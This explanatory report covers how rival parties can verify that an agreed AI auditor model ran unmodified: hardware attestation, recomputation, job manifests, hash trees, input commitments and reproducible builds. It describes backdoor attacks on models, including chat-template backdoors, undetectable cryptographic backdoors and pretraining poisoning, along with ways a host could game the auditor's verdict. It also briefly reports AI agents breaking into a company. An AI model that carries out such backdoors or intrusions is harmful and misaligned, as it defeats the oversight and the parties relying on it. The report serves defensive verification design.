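# Showing rivals that an agreed AI auditor ran unmodified: hardware attestation, recomputation and cryptographic proof

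## What two rivals must show each other, and with what tools

An AI auditor is a model that examines one party's private data on behalf of another party and returns only a finding. It suits parties who have agreed on a rule but do not trust each other to keep it, such as two states with a treaty limiting some kind of AI development, or two companies that have promised to stay out of a line of research. The inspected party holds records that would show whether it kept the rule but has good reasons not to hand them over, and the relying party has no reason to accept the inspected party's own summary.

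The traditional go-between is a human inspector whom both sides accept, but inspectors remember what they see, and nobody can check what they pass on. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts them with computer code, which programmers can write so that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result, and which all parties can inspect "down to the byte" before it runs. An older method from cryptography, secure multi-party computation, lets the parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing else. The function must be written as a circuit of elementary operations. For a question like "does this memo describe a forbidden experiment?", the only circuit anyone has is a large neural network, and running one under multi-party computation is extremely slow.

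For such cases, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party. The parties agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, and limits on what may go in and come out. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its secrets. Both approve a fixed prompt, and the model reads the code and the database and can output only YES or NO. The proposal requires that the model retain nothing between runs, that the paths by which information enters and leaves stay fixed, and that the model be trustworthy and good enough for the task. The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, as the paper acknowledges, partly because a question in ordinary language does not define an exact function that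 could be used to prove an answer correct. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have since built a version of the idea in protected hardware, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Outside inspection of AI developers became a political issue in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, the company he heads, has begun working with the embedded outside evaluators it pledged to admit. OpenAI has made a similar pledge. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to an external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. These pledges concern human evaluators, and secrecy already limits them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"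 doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from one of its assessors for security or intellectual property reasons.

### The claim in five parts

An auditor model has to run on a machine that someone physically holds and operates. That party, the host, could run something else and report whatever answer it wanted. Both sides therefore need evidence about the run itself.

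Suppose the two sides choose an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download, with 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 64 GB, which would fit on the single 94 GB graphics processor that Duddu and He used. The inspected party holds 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 20 million tokens in total. The model reads each document separately and decides whether it shows a violation. A few lines of ordinary code then reduce the 10,000 answers to one bit, which is "violation" if the model found one in any document. The relying party receives only that bit, so a run can reveal at most one bit of the inspected party's secrets, however the model behaves.

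The claim that this job ran as agreed has five parts:

1. **The right model.** The weights in the machine were the agreed 32 billion numbers. A dishonest host might substitute a cheaper model, or a copy that someone has retrained to overlook one topic.
2. **The right program and settings.** These include the software that runs the model, the prompt, the numerical precision and the rule that turns 10,000 answers into one. A changed sentence in the prompt can reverse a verdict while every weight stays in place.
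3. **The right inputs.** The model read all 10,000 documents as the inspected party had fixed them in advance. Since one document is enough for a violation, dropping one document is enough to hide it.
4. **One run only.** A model's answers can vary between runs, because the software may choose words at random or because rounding differs. Suppose that exactly one document shows a violation, that the model catches it nine times in ten, and that it raises no false alarms. A host who quietly runs the job ten times then has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of obtaining at least one clean verdict to show.
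5. **The verdict reported as computed.** The bit that reaches the relying party is the bit that the program produced.

Shumailov and colleagues ask for a way to verify the model, the prompt and the limits on input and output, but not the number of runs. That omission matters a great deal when one party profits from a particular answer, though little when both only want a private answer to a shared question. The inspected party also has reason to care about the number of runs, because each additional run with a different prompt or subset of documents releases another bit.

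### Six tools and three grounds of trust

A **hash function** turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long under the common SHA-256 standard. If one of the 32 billion weights changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A party can also publish the hash of documents it has not yet revealed, called a commitment, so that others can detect any later change to them. A hash identifies a file but does not show whether any computer ever ran it.

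The holder of a secret key can use it to produce a **digital signature** for a message, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. Both rivals can sign the same list of hashes and settings, so that neither can later claim to have agreed to a different one.

An **enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software, from reading or changing it. Some recent Nvidia graphics processors have a comparable mode. Without it, a 64 GB model would run far too slowly.

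**Attestation report.** When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and records the result, called the measurement. On request the hardware then produces a signed statement,

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m, n, d),$$

in which $sk$ is a secret key inside the hardware, $m$ is the measurement, $n$ is a random number that the relying party has just chosen, and $d$ is a hash of data that the program wants to tie to the report, such as the inputs and the verdict. The relying party checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the chip maker. It also compares $m$ with the measurement it expects and recomputes $d$ where it can, while the fresh $n$ prevents the host from presenting an old report. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried the simplest forgeries on a system of this kind.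 Changing a line of the program produced the wrong measurement in 10 trials out of 10, and the checks caught all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered answers. These trials confirm that the checking software works; none of them attacked the hardware.

In recomputation, a second computer outside the host's control runs the same job on the same inputs and compares the results. This needs no special chip, but the second computer needs access to the documents. Harack suggests using a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The original machine issues commitments while it works, and the party that ran the job later brings its data to the neutral site, where checking the data against the commitments exposes any substitution. Comparing the results is awkward because two honest runs of a large model do not always agree to the last digit.

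A **proof of inference** is a piece of data that the host computes alongside the verdict. Apart from a negligible chance of error, it passes a mathematical check only if the stated model gives the stated output on the committed input. The checker doesn't have to repeat the work or trust the machine. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the documents. Duddu and He use "proof of inference" differently, for a statement that an enclave signs. The obstacle is computing time. Their paper puts the overhead of private cryptographic inference, a related problem, at hundreds of seconds per token. At 100 seconds per token, one machine would take about 63 years to process the 20 million tokens in the example.

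Every scheme uses hashes and signatures, but the methods differ in what else the rivals must trust. Attestation relies on the chip maker being honest and on the chip resisting tampering by whoever holds it. Recomputation relies on the second computer being independent, because agreement between two machines under the same control is not evidence. A proof of inference relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve, and on proof software without errors. Published designs for verifying treaties tend to combine methods because one can still work when another fails. For example, a proof can stay sound when the chip maker is dishonest, and a neutral data centre can expose a forged attestation report.

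### Who the adversary is

Most commercial work on enclaves assumes a limited threat. A cloud customer fears other customers, intruders, and perhaps a curious employee with access to the management software, but usually trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings and not to take its own servers apart. Jin and colleagues, who ran their system on Amazon's cloud, trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Duddu and He treat all software outside the enclave as hostile, but they trust the hardware manufacturer and exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, power use or other physical traces.

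Between rivals, the host may be the inspected party itself. It may own the machine, control the operating system, restart the computer at will, and open the case to attach instruments such as an interposer, a small board that sits between the processor and its memory. It may also have a state's money and laboratories, and months to use them. Published attacks on enclaves have relied on this kind of access to the machine. They threaten more than secrecy, because a host that extracts the chip's signing key can sign a report for a run that never took place.

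Harack considers current enclaves probably good enough for low- and medium-sensitivity work, such as commercial models. He cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organisations. For state secrets, he thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on enclaves against a determined United States or China. He is writing mainly about keeping data private, but his judgement also applies to whether an auditor's verdict can be trusted, because that depends on the same hardware.

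The relying party is also an adversary. It wants to learn more than one bit, and it may have proposed an auditor model with a hidden flaw. If it hosts the machine, it could try to read the documents or manufacture a violation. The chip maker may not be neutral either. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese party would have to ask whether Washington could compel one of them to certify a false key. As a thought experiment in how far parties might go to escape such doubts, Shumailov and colleagues describe a chip that implements one open model and nothing else. The parties would X-ray the chip, compare it with its blueprints, and operate it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

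### What an unmodified run leaves open

If all five parts of the claim hold, the relying party knows which computation produced the bit, but not whether the bit is correct.

In tests by Jin and colleagues, an open safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. An enclave would have attested to those runs just as it would to error-free ones. Newer and larger models do better, but under the "any single document" rule even a small error rate matters. If the auditor model wrongly flags one innocent document in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an honest inspected party with 10,000 documents faces a 63% chance of a false "violation". Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in a million. Human investigators who delegate to AI have already had trouble with its accuracy. The researchers who examined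 OpenAI after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 handed much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, describing the results as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

A separate danger is that the inspected party wrote the documents and can plant sentences that steer the model towards "no violation". Since the weights are public, it can rehearse on its own copy until the trick works. Keeping the weights secret would make rehearsal harder, but Shumailov and colleagues note that it would also make full attestation impractical, because the parties could not check what they were attesting. Jin and colleagues face the same difficulty with their open guardrail and warn against advertising proof that it ran as proof of safety.

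A matching hash also cannot reveal behaviour that someone trained into the model before the parties chose it. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to some trigger phrase, still matches its own hash. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the parties have already vetted the model for such defects. That is a large assumption, because the inspection "down to the byte" that Harack describes works for the program around the model, but nobody can read 32 billion weights and predict what the model will do.

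A similar question is whether the documents are complete. A commitment shows that the 10,000 files did not change after the inspected party published the hash, but that party may have left out an incriminating memo the day before.

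## Agreeing the model, the program and the inputs before the run

An attestation report or a recomputation can show only that a run matched a description, so the two sides first have to write that description. In the worked example, it is a job manifest, a short file of hashes and settings that both sides sign. The host controls any setting left out of the manifest and can use it to change the verdict.

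### The manifest, line by line

| Entry | Content in the worked example | What a host could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One hash covering all 64 GB, with the rule for computing it | Run a cheaper or retrained model |
| Tokenizer | Hash of the file that cuts text into tokens | Cut the text differently, so that the model misreads it |
| Number format | 16-bit floating point, no conversion on loading | Round the agreed weights to 4 bits as they load, which saves money and costs accuracy |
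| System prompt and chat template | Full text and hash of each | Reword the question or shorten the documents |
| Sampling settings and seed | Always take the most probable next token; seed 0 | Try random seeds until the answer suits |
| Decision rule | Flag a document if the model gives YES a probability of 0.5 or more; one flag means "violation" | Raise the threshold until nothing crosses it |
| Software image | Hash of the complete disk image, with operating system, drivers and the program that runs the model | Alter the program |
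| Output filter | A few lines of code that release one bit at a fixed time | Send out more than the verdict, or hide a message in its timing |
| Permitted inputs | One hash covering all 10,000 documents, their number, and a limit of 2,000 tokens each | Drop or swap documents |

The system prompt is the standing instruction to the model. The chat template is a small program, supplied with most open-weight models, that wraps the instruction and the document in the markers used in the model's training.

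A changed program or template can alter the verdict even when the hash of the model's weights matches. Suppose that document 4,217 describes a forbidden experiment and the agreed model gives YES a probability of 0.62. Under the manifest's rule, the verdict is "violation". If the host's copy of the program has a threshold of 0.7, the model still gives 0.62 but the verdict is "clean". Even with the agreed threshold, a template that passes on only the first 1,500 tokens of each document will hide a violation on the last page of a longer document.

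In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of eighteen open-weight models without changing any weights. Answers to ordinary inputs were not measurably worse, but when the input contained a chosen phrase, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The altered files also passed all the automated security scans on the largest platform for sharing open models. A widely used file format stores the template and weights together, so a hash of the whole file covers both. However, the program that runs the model may ignore the stored template and use another, so the manifest has to name the template that the program loads. People can read a template, unlike weights, but a malicious change could be easy to miss, since Fogel and colleagues needed to add fewer than ten lines to templates that may run to hundreds.

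The decision rule is likely to take the longest to negotiate. An honest inspected party will ask for a rule that requires two flags, because that cuts its risk of a false "violation" from 63% to about 26%. But the rule also helps a guilty party. If exactly one document shows a violation and the model catches it nine times in ten, requiring two flags raises the chance of a clean verdict from about 4% to about 40%. Any change to the rule that lowers one risk raises the other, so the parties can lower both only by picking a more accurate model or adding a way to contest a flag.

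### Hashing 64 GB as a tree

A single hash over the whole 64 GB would identify the model, but anyone who wanted to check one layer would have to read all of it. A hash tree avoids this. The program cuts the file into 64,000 pieces of 1 MB, $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left:

$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, p_i), \qquad h_{\text{parent}} = H(1 \,\|\, h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}}).$$

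Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "followed by". The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a piece of the file. Since $2^{16}$ is 65,536, sixteen rounds of pairing are enough for 64,000 pieces. To check piece 40,000 without the rest of the file, a person needs the piece and the sixteen neighbouring hashes along its path to the root, which total 512 bytes. If one weight in the piece has changed, hashing along the path gives a different root.

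*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends much the same. One hash is enough for a small model, larger models need a hash for each file, and the largest need hashes for portions of files, which also lets several processors hash at once. A single root hash then identifies the whole model in other documents. Both sides must follow exactly the same hashing procedure. If one side uses a different piece size, such as 4 MB, lists the files in a different order or stores the same numbers in another file format, it will compute a different root hash from an identical model. The first line of the manifest therefore includes the hashing rule as well as the hash. CoSAI also advises checking a model immediately before loading it from disk into memory. Between rivals, the program inside the enclave must do this check, because the other side would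 have to trust the host's report of any check the host ran earlier.

### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file but not who vouches for it. A signature ties the hash to an identity, so that the claim becomes, in CoSAI's wording, "model X has been generated with this digest, as attested by identity A". The signer can also attest to other facts, such as the process and data that produced the model or its score on a test. Anyone who finds that the signer made a false claim can stop trusting that identity.

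Model makers have begun to sign releases in this way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which one signed list holds the hashes of the weights, the configuration files, the tokenizer and any datasets. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalogue with it since March 2025. The signer can use an ordinary long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can sign anything with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the signer proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log, where the company can notice if a rogue employee has signed something in its name.

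The two rivals can use the maker's signature to check that their file is the one the maker released, wherever they downloaded it. They still have to sign the job manifest themselves, and may prefer plain keys that each generates itself to a certificate authority that neither controls, which OMS allows. The OMS list covers only the first few lines of the manifest and does not yet include a threshold or an output filter, but CoSAI notes that signers can add fields to the format. CoSAI also warns that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

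### Auditor in a box

*Attestable Audits* (2025) had already described a protocol for testing a model on benchmarks, in which the parties load agreed models, test code and datasets into an enclave and publish the results in a public registry. The open-source prototype of *Auditor in a box* instead uses an agreed open model as the auditor, which inspects private data for two parties who distrust each other. It runs in a protected virtual machine from the company Tinfoil.

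The counterpart of the job manifest is a "plan", a graph of steps grouped into input, query and output stages. Each step is either Python code or a call to a named open model with a written policy that the step must satisfy. Both parties sign every step, including the exact text of any code, and the way the steps connect. Each party then encrypts its data to a key that the enclave holds.

In the example plan, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company called OpenBrain may ask what share of her conversations is about work and what share is personal. In the input stage, an open model of 31 billion parameters, about the size of the auditor in the worked example, checks the company's question against the published policy and marks it valid or invalid. Invalid questions never run. The query stage classifies the messages. In the output stage, ordinary code searches the result for personal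 information and enforces a minimum group size of three, and then a model checks the result against the policy again. The company receives the totals only after these checks. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a similar protocol in which any change to the permitted scope requires new signatures from both sides.

The totals in this example contain more than one bit of information. The developers argue that a plan for a sensitive audit should allow only a yes/no question and use ordinary code for the last step, as in the worked example.

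They also give a flagged party a set time to appeal, in case the auditor model has made a mistake. The party can propose a minimal change to the data that removes the flag, such as correcting a typing error, or a second question that would clear it, such as one showing that a public figure's name in its files is really an internal product name. The enclave evaluates either kind of appeal under prompts that both sides have signed. The developers reason that a wrongly flagged party will always have some exonerating evidence and a guilty one will not, and they conclude that it is acceptable for the auditor to be oversensitive.

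An appeals process also lets a dishonest party try edit after edit until one defeats the auditor, so the developers propose an append-only public ledger. It would record each appeal and its outcome, along with a summary of a few words written by a model inside the enclave, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A string of failed appeals would distinguish a cheat from an honest party making an occasional correction that succeeds at the first attempt.

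This would need changes for use between states. A party that may edit its data after a flag could remove evidence of the violation, so once the documents are under a commitment, only the second kind of appeal is acceptable. A party may also prefer losing an appeal to revealing secret evidence that would clear it. Each appeal releases at least one more bit, and the ledger's summaries release more, since five words drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand can carry about 50 bits. Limiting summaries to a fixed list of sixteen would reduce that to four bits.

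The developers say the prototype is at an early stage. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and read each side's data, and restarting the enclave may erase the plans. They have only partly explored how to negotiate a plan, which means finding out how a prompt will behave on data one has never seen. No opponent has yet seriously tried to break the system. They add that even a perfect model could not answer some questions. For example, an auditor asked how a company's computing cluster divides its work may need background information that nobody put in the enclave.

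### Backdoors in a model that both sides accepted

Hashing the weights does not detect a backdoor, because the maker computes the hash after training, when the backdoor is already in the weights. The inspected party would gain most from a backdoor, since it writes the documents and can put the trigger in them. The relying party could also use one. For example, a model that reports a false violation whenever the documents mention a certain technique would reveal that the inspected party uses that technique, even if the accusation later failed on appeal.

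*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave this worry a mathematical form. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications, tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, which it can use to alter a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The firm could sell that service to applicants.

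In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a key and a classifier $\tilde h$ that outputs $-1$ or $+1$. Given any input $x$, the holder of the key can quickly find a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier. They proved that such backdoors exist in two settings, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

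A trainer can backdoor any model so that a tester who can only query it won't find the backdoor. The altered model changes its answer when an input carries a valid digital signature. Nobody without the signing key can forge a signature, so a tester could run the model on sample documents for years without finding one on which it differs from the original. Rivals who choose an open-weight model can also inspect its internals, where this kind of backdoor is not guaranteed to stay hidden.

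The second construction's backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers at the start. Telling the tampered numbers from honest ones would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers simple classifiers of a particular design, not a language model with 32 billion parameters. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to any training method that ends with an obfuscation step, which rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand it, and shows how the idea could carry over to language models. An ordinary open-weight release includes no such step, so for the model in the worked example there is no proof that a backdoor could stay hidden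 or that an inspector would find it.

Experiments with scanners are more encouraging, within limits. Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Another method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), came close to a planted trigger word in a model of 7 billion parameters without setting off the hidden behaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone in 14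 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in small models. When the attacker adapted to the scan, the trigger still left a trace in the weights, but the scan no longer ranked it first, and Khilar reports no fix. A state that supplies the auditor model would adapt too, since it can run every published scanner on its own model before offering it.

Other defences try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-type backdoors can survive further training by the recipient. They also considered proof that the training itself went as specified, with random numbers drawn jointly by several servers, at least one of them honest. That would block their own backdoor constructions, but the proof takes far more computation than the training, and it fits only cases where the maker contributes computing power and no expertise. Adding random noise to the inputs helps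 only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

The parties could choose a model that a third party published and signed before anyone proposed the audit. This is safer than using a model made for the purpose, because the maker had less reason to prepare for the audit. They could also use several models from makers in different countries and let the majority decide, so that a saboteur would have to control three models out of five, for example.

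The manifest would have to state whether the models vote on each document or on the whole collection. Suppose five models each wrongly flag one innocent document in 10,000, with independent errors. Over 10,000 innocent documents, a single model has a 63% chance of reporting a false "violation". A majority vote on each document cuts that chance to about one in ten million, because three models must err on the same document. If each model instead gives one verdict on the whole collection and the majority verdict stands, the chance rises to 74%, because each model is more likely than not to raise a false alarm.

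The figure of one in ten million is too optimistic, since models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Backdoors may not be independent either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies an attacker who does not know how a model will be trained and can only add a small amount of text to its public training data. The backdoors could persist through ordinary later training, and they succeeded more often in larger models. The experiments tested agents, not models that read documents, but if five makers all train on the same public web, one attacker might reach all five.

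*Auditor in a box* suggests a variant that takes less compute, in which the enclave picks one of several agreed models at random for each run. This is meant to counter planted sentences, which would have to work on every candidate. It protects less well against a backdoor than a vote does. A saboteur who controls one model in five would succeed in one run in five, while a majority vote would stop the backdoor every time. The developers also suggest that each side place its own secret detector for planted sentences in front of the model. The detector could read everything but return only a few bits. Each side would then have to let code it has never seen read its documents, although the manifest could list each detector's hash so that nobody could replace it later.

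### Committing to the inputs when they are created

A run on false documents can still pass attestation. The last line of the manifest fixes the 10,000 documents with a separate hash tree, which takes fourteen rounds of pairing. Before starting the audit, the program recomputes the root from the documents it received and stops if the root differs. Each document $x$ should enter the tree as $H(0 \,\|\, r \,\|\, x)$, where $r$ is a random number that the inspected party keeps secret until the run. Without $r$, a relying party that had obtained a suspicious memo elsewhere could hash it and check whether it appears in the tree.

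This stops any change after the signing, but the inspected party could have written 10,000 harmless documents the night before. The remedy is to commit to records when they are created, before the party knows what anyone will ask. A document server could publish a root hash every night that also covers the previous night's root, so that nobody could later insert or remove a file without breaking the chain. However, the server belongs to the inspected party, which could still choose what to store on it.

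*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written with rival states in mind, therefore proposes that a network tap make the commitment instead of the inspected party. The records of interest are the requests and answers that pass through the machines in an AI data centre. The tap sits on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. It copies the passing traffic, hashes it in groups of packets without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes. Its logic is fixed and as simple as possible, which leaves little to attack. The tap does not report the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. Instead, each side notes when the hashes arrive.

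An optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, delivers the same hashes to both parties. The inspected party keeps the full traffic and recomputes the hashes from it to check that the tap has sent nothing else. It also indexes which stretch of hashes belongs to which file or answer. The relying party holds only the hashes. Weeks later it can pick some of them at random, and the inspected party must bring the matching traffic to a sealed room inside its own facility, where computers check the traffic against the hashes and examine it.

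The challenge fails outright if the record is missing or does not match its hash. If the record matches but repeating the computation gives a different answer, the index may be false or the equipment faulty, and the parties have to investigate. If the computers in the room give different results, nothing leaves the room and the discrepancy is investigated.

The chance that random challenges expose cheating depends on its scale. If the inspected party cannot produce honest originals for 1% of its records, 300 challenges will expose it with 95% probability ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). If it is hiding one record among a million, the same 300 challenges have a 0.03% chance of finding it. The draft assumes that a cheat's priority is to avoid discovery, so even a moderate risk each month may be too high. This assumption suits a rule against large-scale activity, such as a covert training run. If a single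 document can break the rule, the auditor model has to read everything, and the challenges only check that the archive is genuine.

Showing that nothing was left out is harder than showing that the archive is intact. *Auditor in a box* calls for an outside evaluator who has access to the whole organisation, chooses which systems feed the auditor, and returns periodically to check that they still do. For data centres, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds two technical tests. One requires that everything leaving the servers be explained by what went in, so an undeclared job would show up as unexplained output. The other, the memory challenge, uses a device that requests randomly chosen bytes a machine is supposed to hold and times the reply, which will be late if the machine has to fetch them from elsewhere. Filling all the memory with random data before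 the challenge can show that no room remains for a hidden program. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred AI chips, and hours for their disks.

Much of this has not been built or demonstrated. According to the draft, no known commercial tap hashes traffic at full speed, although the research problem is mostly solved. Nobody has built a fixed-hardware version of the companion device that would remove hidden messages from the traffic's timing and headers. Nobody has shown that reply times across a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. The perimeter also needs guards and sensors, because a host could send data past the tap by radio or sound, or have someone carry it out.

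Even a perfect tap commits a party only to what crosses the cable, so a memo written on a laptop that never joined the network leaves no hash. A memo that does cross the cable may have been false when it was written, and it can't be tested by repeating a computation, as a record of an AI computation can. A failed hash check may come from tampering, a disk fault or a mistake in the checking software. The draft asks the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failure and decide whether it was error or malice, but leaves them to work out the steps.

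## Building software that both sides can reproduce and read

The job manifest identifies the software by a hash of the complete disk image, so a matching measurement proves only that this image is running. If the inspected party built the image, it could have added an instruction to skip every document containing a certain word, and the measurement would still match on every run.

To rule this out, the relying party has to read the source code, or have an expert it trusts read it, and then confirm that the image was built from that code and nothing else. According to *Dstack* (2025), which describes a system for running ordinary programs in enclaves, a developer may publish one version of the code and deploy another, or an intruder may add something during the build. The usual remedy, described in *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026), is to compile the published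 source and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the hardware measured. Ordinary users can rely on a few volunteers to do this, but each rival has to do it itself.

### A reproducible build, step by step

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file. In the worked example, the two sides would proceed roughly as follows.

1. They write a lock file that names every source file, package and tool that goes into the image, including the compiler, with the hash of each.
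2. They download everything on the list once, keep copies, and build with the network switched off. Many build scripts fetch the newest version of a package, which can change overnight or disappear.
3. Each side builds in a clean environment with the same folder names, language settings, number of processor cores and clock. Compilers can write the date or the folder path into the finished program, and some builds copy in every environment variable, one of which may give the number of cores.
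4. They fix the order of work. An operating system may list the files in a folder in any order, and when several compilations run in parallel, the order in which they finish can affect the output.
5. They pack the disk image with sorted file names and with a constant date and owner for every file, because common archive formats record both.
6. Each side computes the hash and the expected measurement on its own machine. If the values agree, both sign the manifest.

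*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) includes a table of the causes of mismatch, of which timestamps make up 30% and file paths 16%. Most causes are easy to fix once found, but finding them is harder because two different hashes don't show where the files differ.

Few enclave projects reach step 6. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 of them, drawn from a public list and two cloud companies' marketplaces. In 88 cases the developers did not offer both source code and a reference to compare builds with. Of the other 27, the researchers matched 7 by following the public instructions and 3 more after the developers sent missing details. One framework matched only when built in the same folder that its release servers had used. The instructions for another specified Ubuntu 22.04, but the developers had built the official release on Debian 11. Two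 projects generated a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. Nobody found the cause of 11 of the 17 failures.

Most of these projects use an older Intel technology that isolates a single program, whereas a GPU (graphics processor) job runs in a protected virtual machine. The evidence for protected virtual machines is limited but better. All four projects for AMD's version that supplied source code and a reference measurement matched without help. In the one comparable Intel project, two of the five measurement registers matched. The build tool also mattered. Among the non-academic projects, 3 of the 7 that used tools designed to fix every dependency were reproducible, against 3 of the 57 with no stated build system. Ten of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed said they did not prioritise reproducibility or had not considered it.

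Two images can also match without either side having checked them against source code. If both sides install the same precompiled copy of a library, their images will agree because both downloaded the same file. To close this gap, the parties would have to rebuild every package from source, and a general-purpose operating system has many packages. In November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, were reproducible. An image with 300 typical Debian packages would include about 14 that were not, and the parties would have to repair them, remove them or accept them without confirming that they match their source code.

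Some developers avoid the problem by running the build inside an enclave. The hardware then signs a statement that a particular program was built from particular source code. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe an open-source tool of this kind from their company, Confidential.ai. Its users need to reproduce only the image of the build tool and can then check a signature for each program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends the idea to code that its owner keeps secret. The relying party receives the hash of the source and the measurement of the resulting program, but neither file. Rivals could use this for the secret detectors that each side might place in front of the auditor model. Rebuilding is safer for everything else, because a host that can forge a report about the audit could also forge one about the build. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks, including interposers,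 from the threats their tool addresses.

### The layers beneath the auditor model

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the evidence to be reliable. The table lists its parts from the lowest layer up for a typical job on one Nvidia GPU.

| Layer | Is the source public? | Can both sides rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU chips | No | No |
| Security processors, which check firmware and sign reports | Not for the GPU; in part for the main processor | Not for the GPU |
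| GPU firmware | No | No |
| Board firmware on the graphics card | No | No |
| GPU driver, part inside the operating system's kernel | Yes | Yes |
| GPU driver, part outside the kernel | No | No |
| Operating system (Linux) | Yes | Mostly |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs | No | No |
| PyTorch, a library for neural networks | Yes | Yes, but it calls CUDA |
| Serving engine, which feeds documents to the model | Yes | Yes |
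| Model code, template, decision rule and output filter | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia published the source code for the kernel part of its driver in May 2022, and its confidential-computing mode works only with that open version. The rest of the driver is closed and is the same whichever version a user installs. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an Nvidia employee said they knew of no plans to publish more. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reports Linux developer Hector Martin's view that Nvidia had moved most of the old kernel driver into closed firmware on the GPU before the release.

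An anonymous blog post, *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*, puts the published part of Nvidia's driver at over 935,000 lines. An inspector who read 1,000 lines a day would need almost four working years for this layer alone. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the closed firmware for three generations of Nvidia's consumer cards takes up 62 MB. Data-centre GPUs use different files, so this figure only indicates the scale. The Linux kernel is far larger than the driver, and no inspection team could read all of it.

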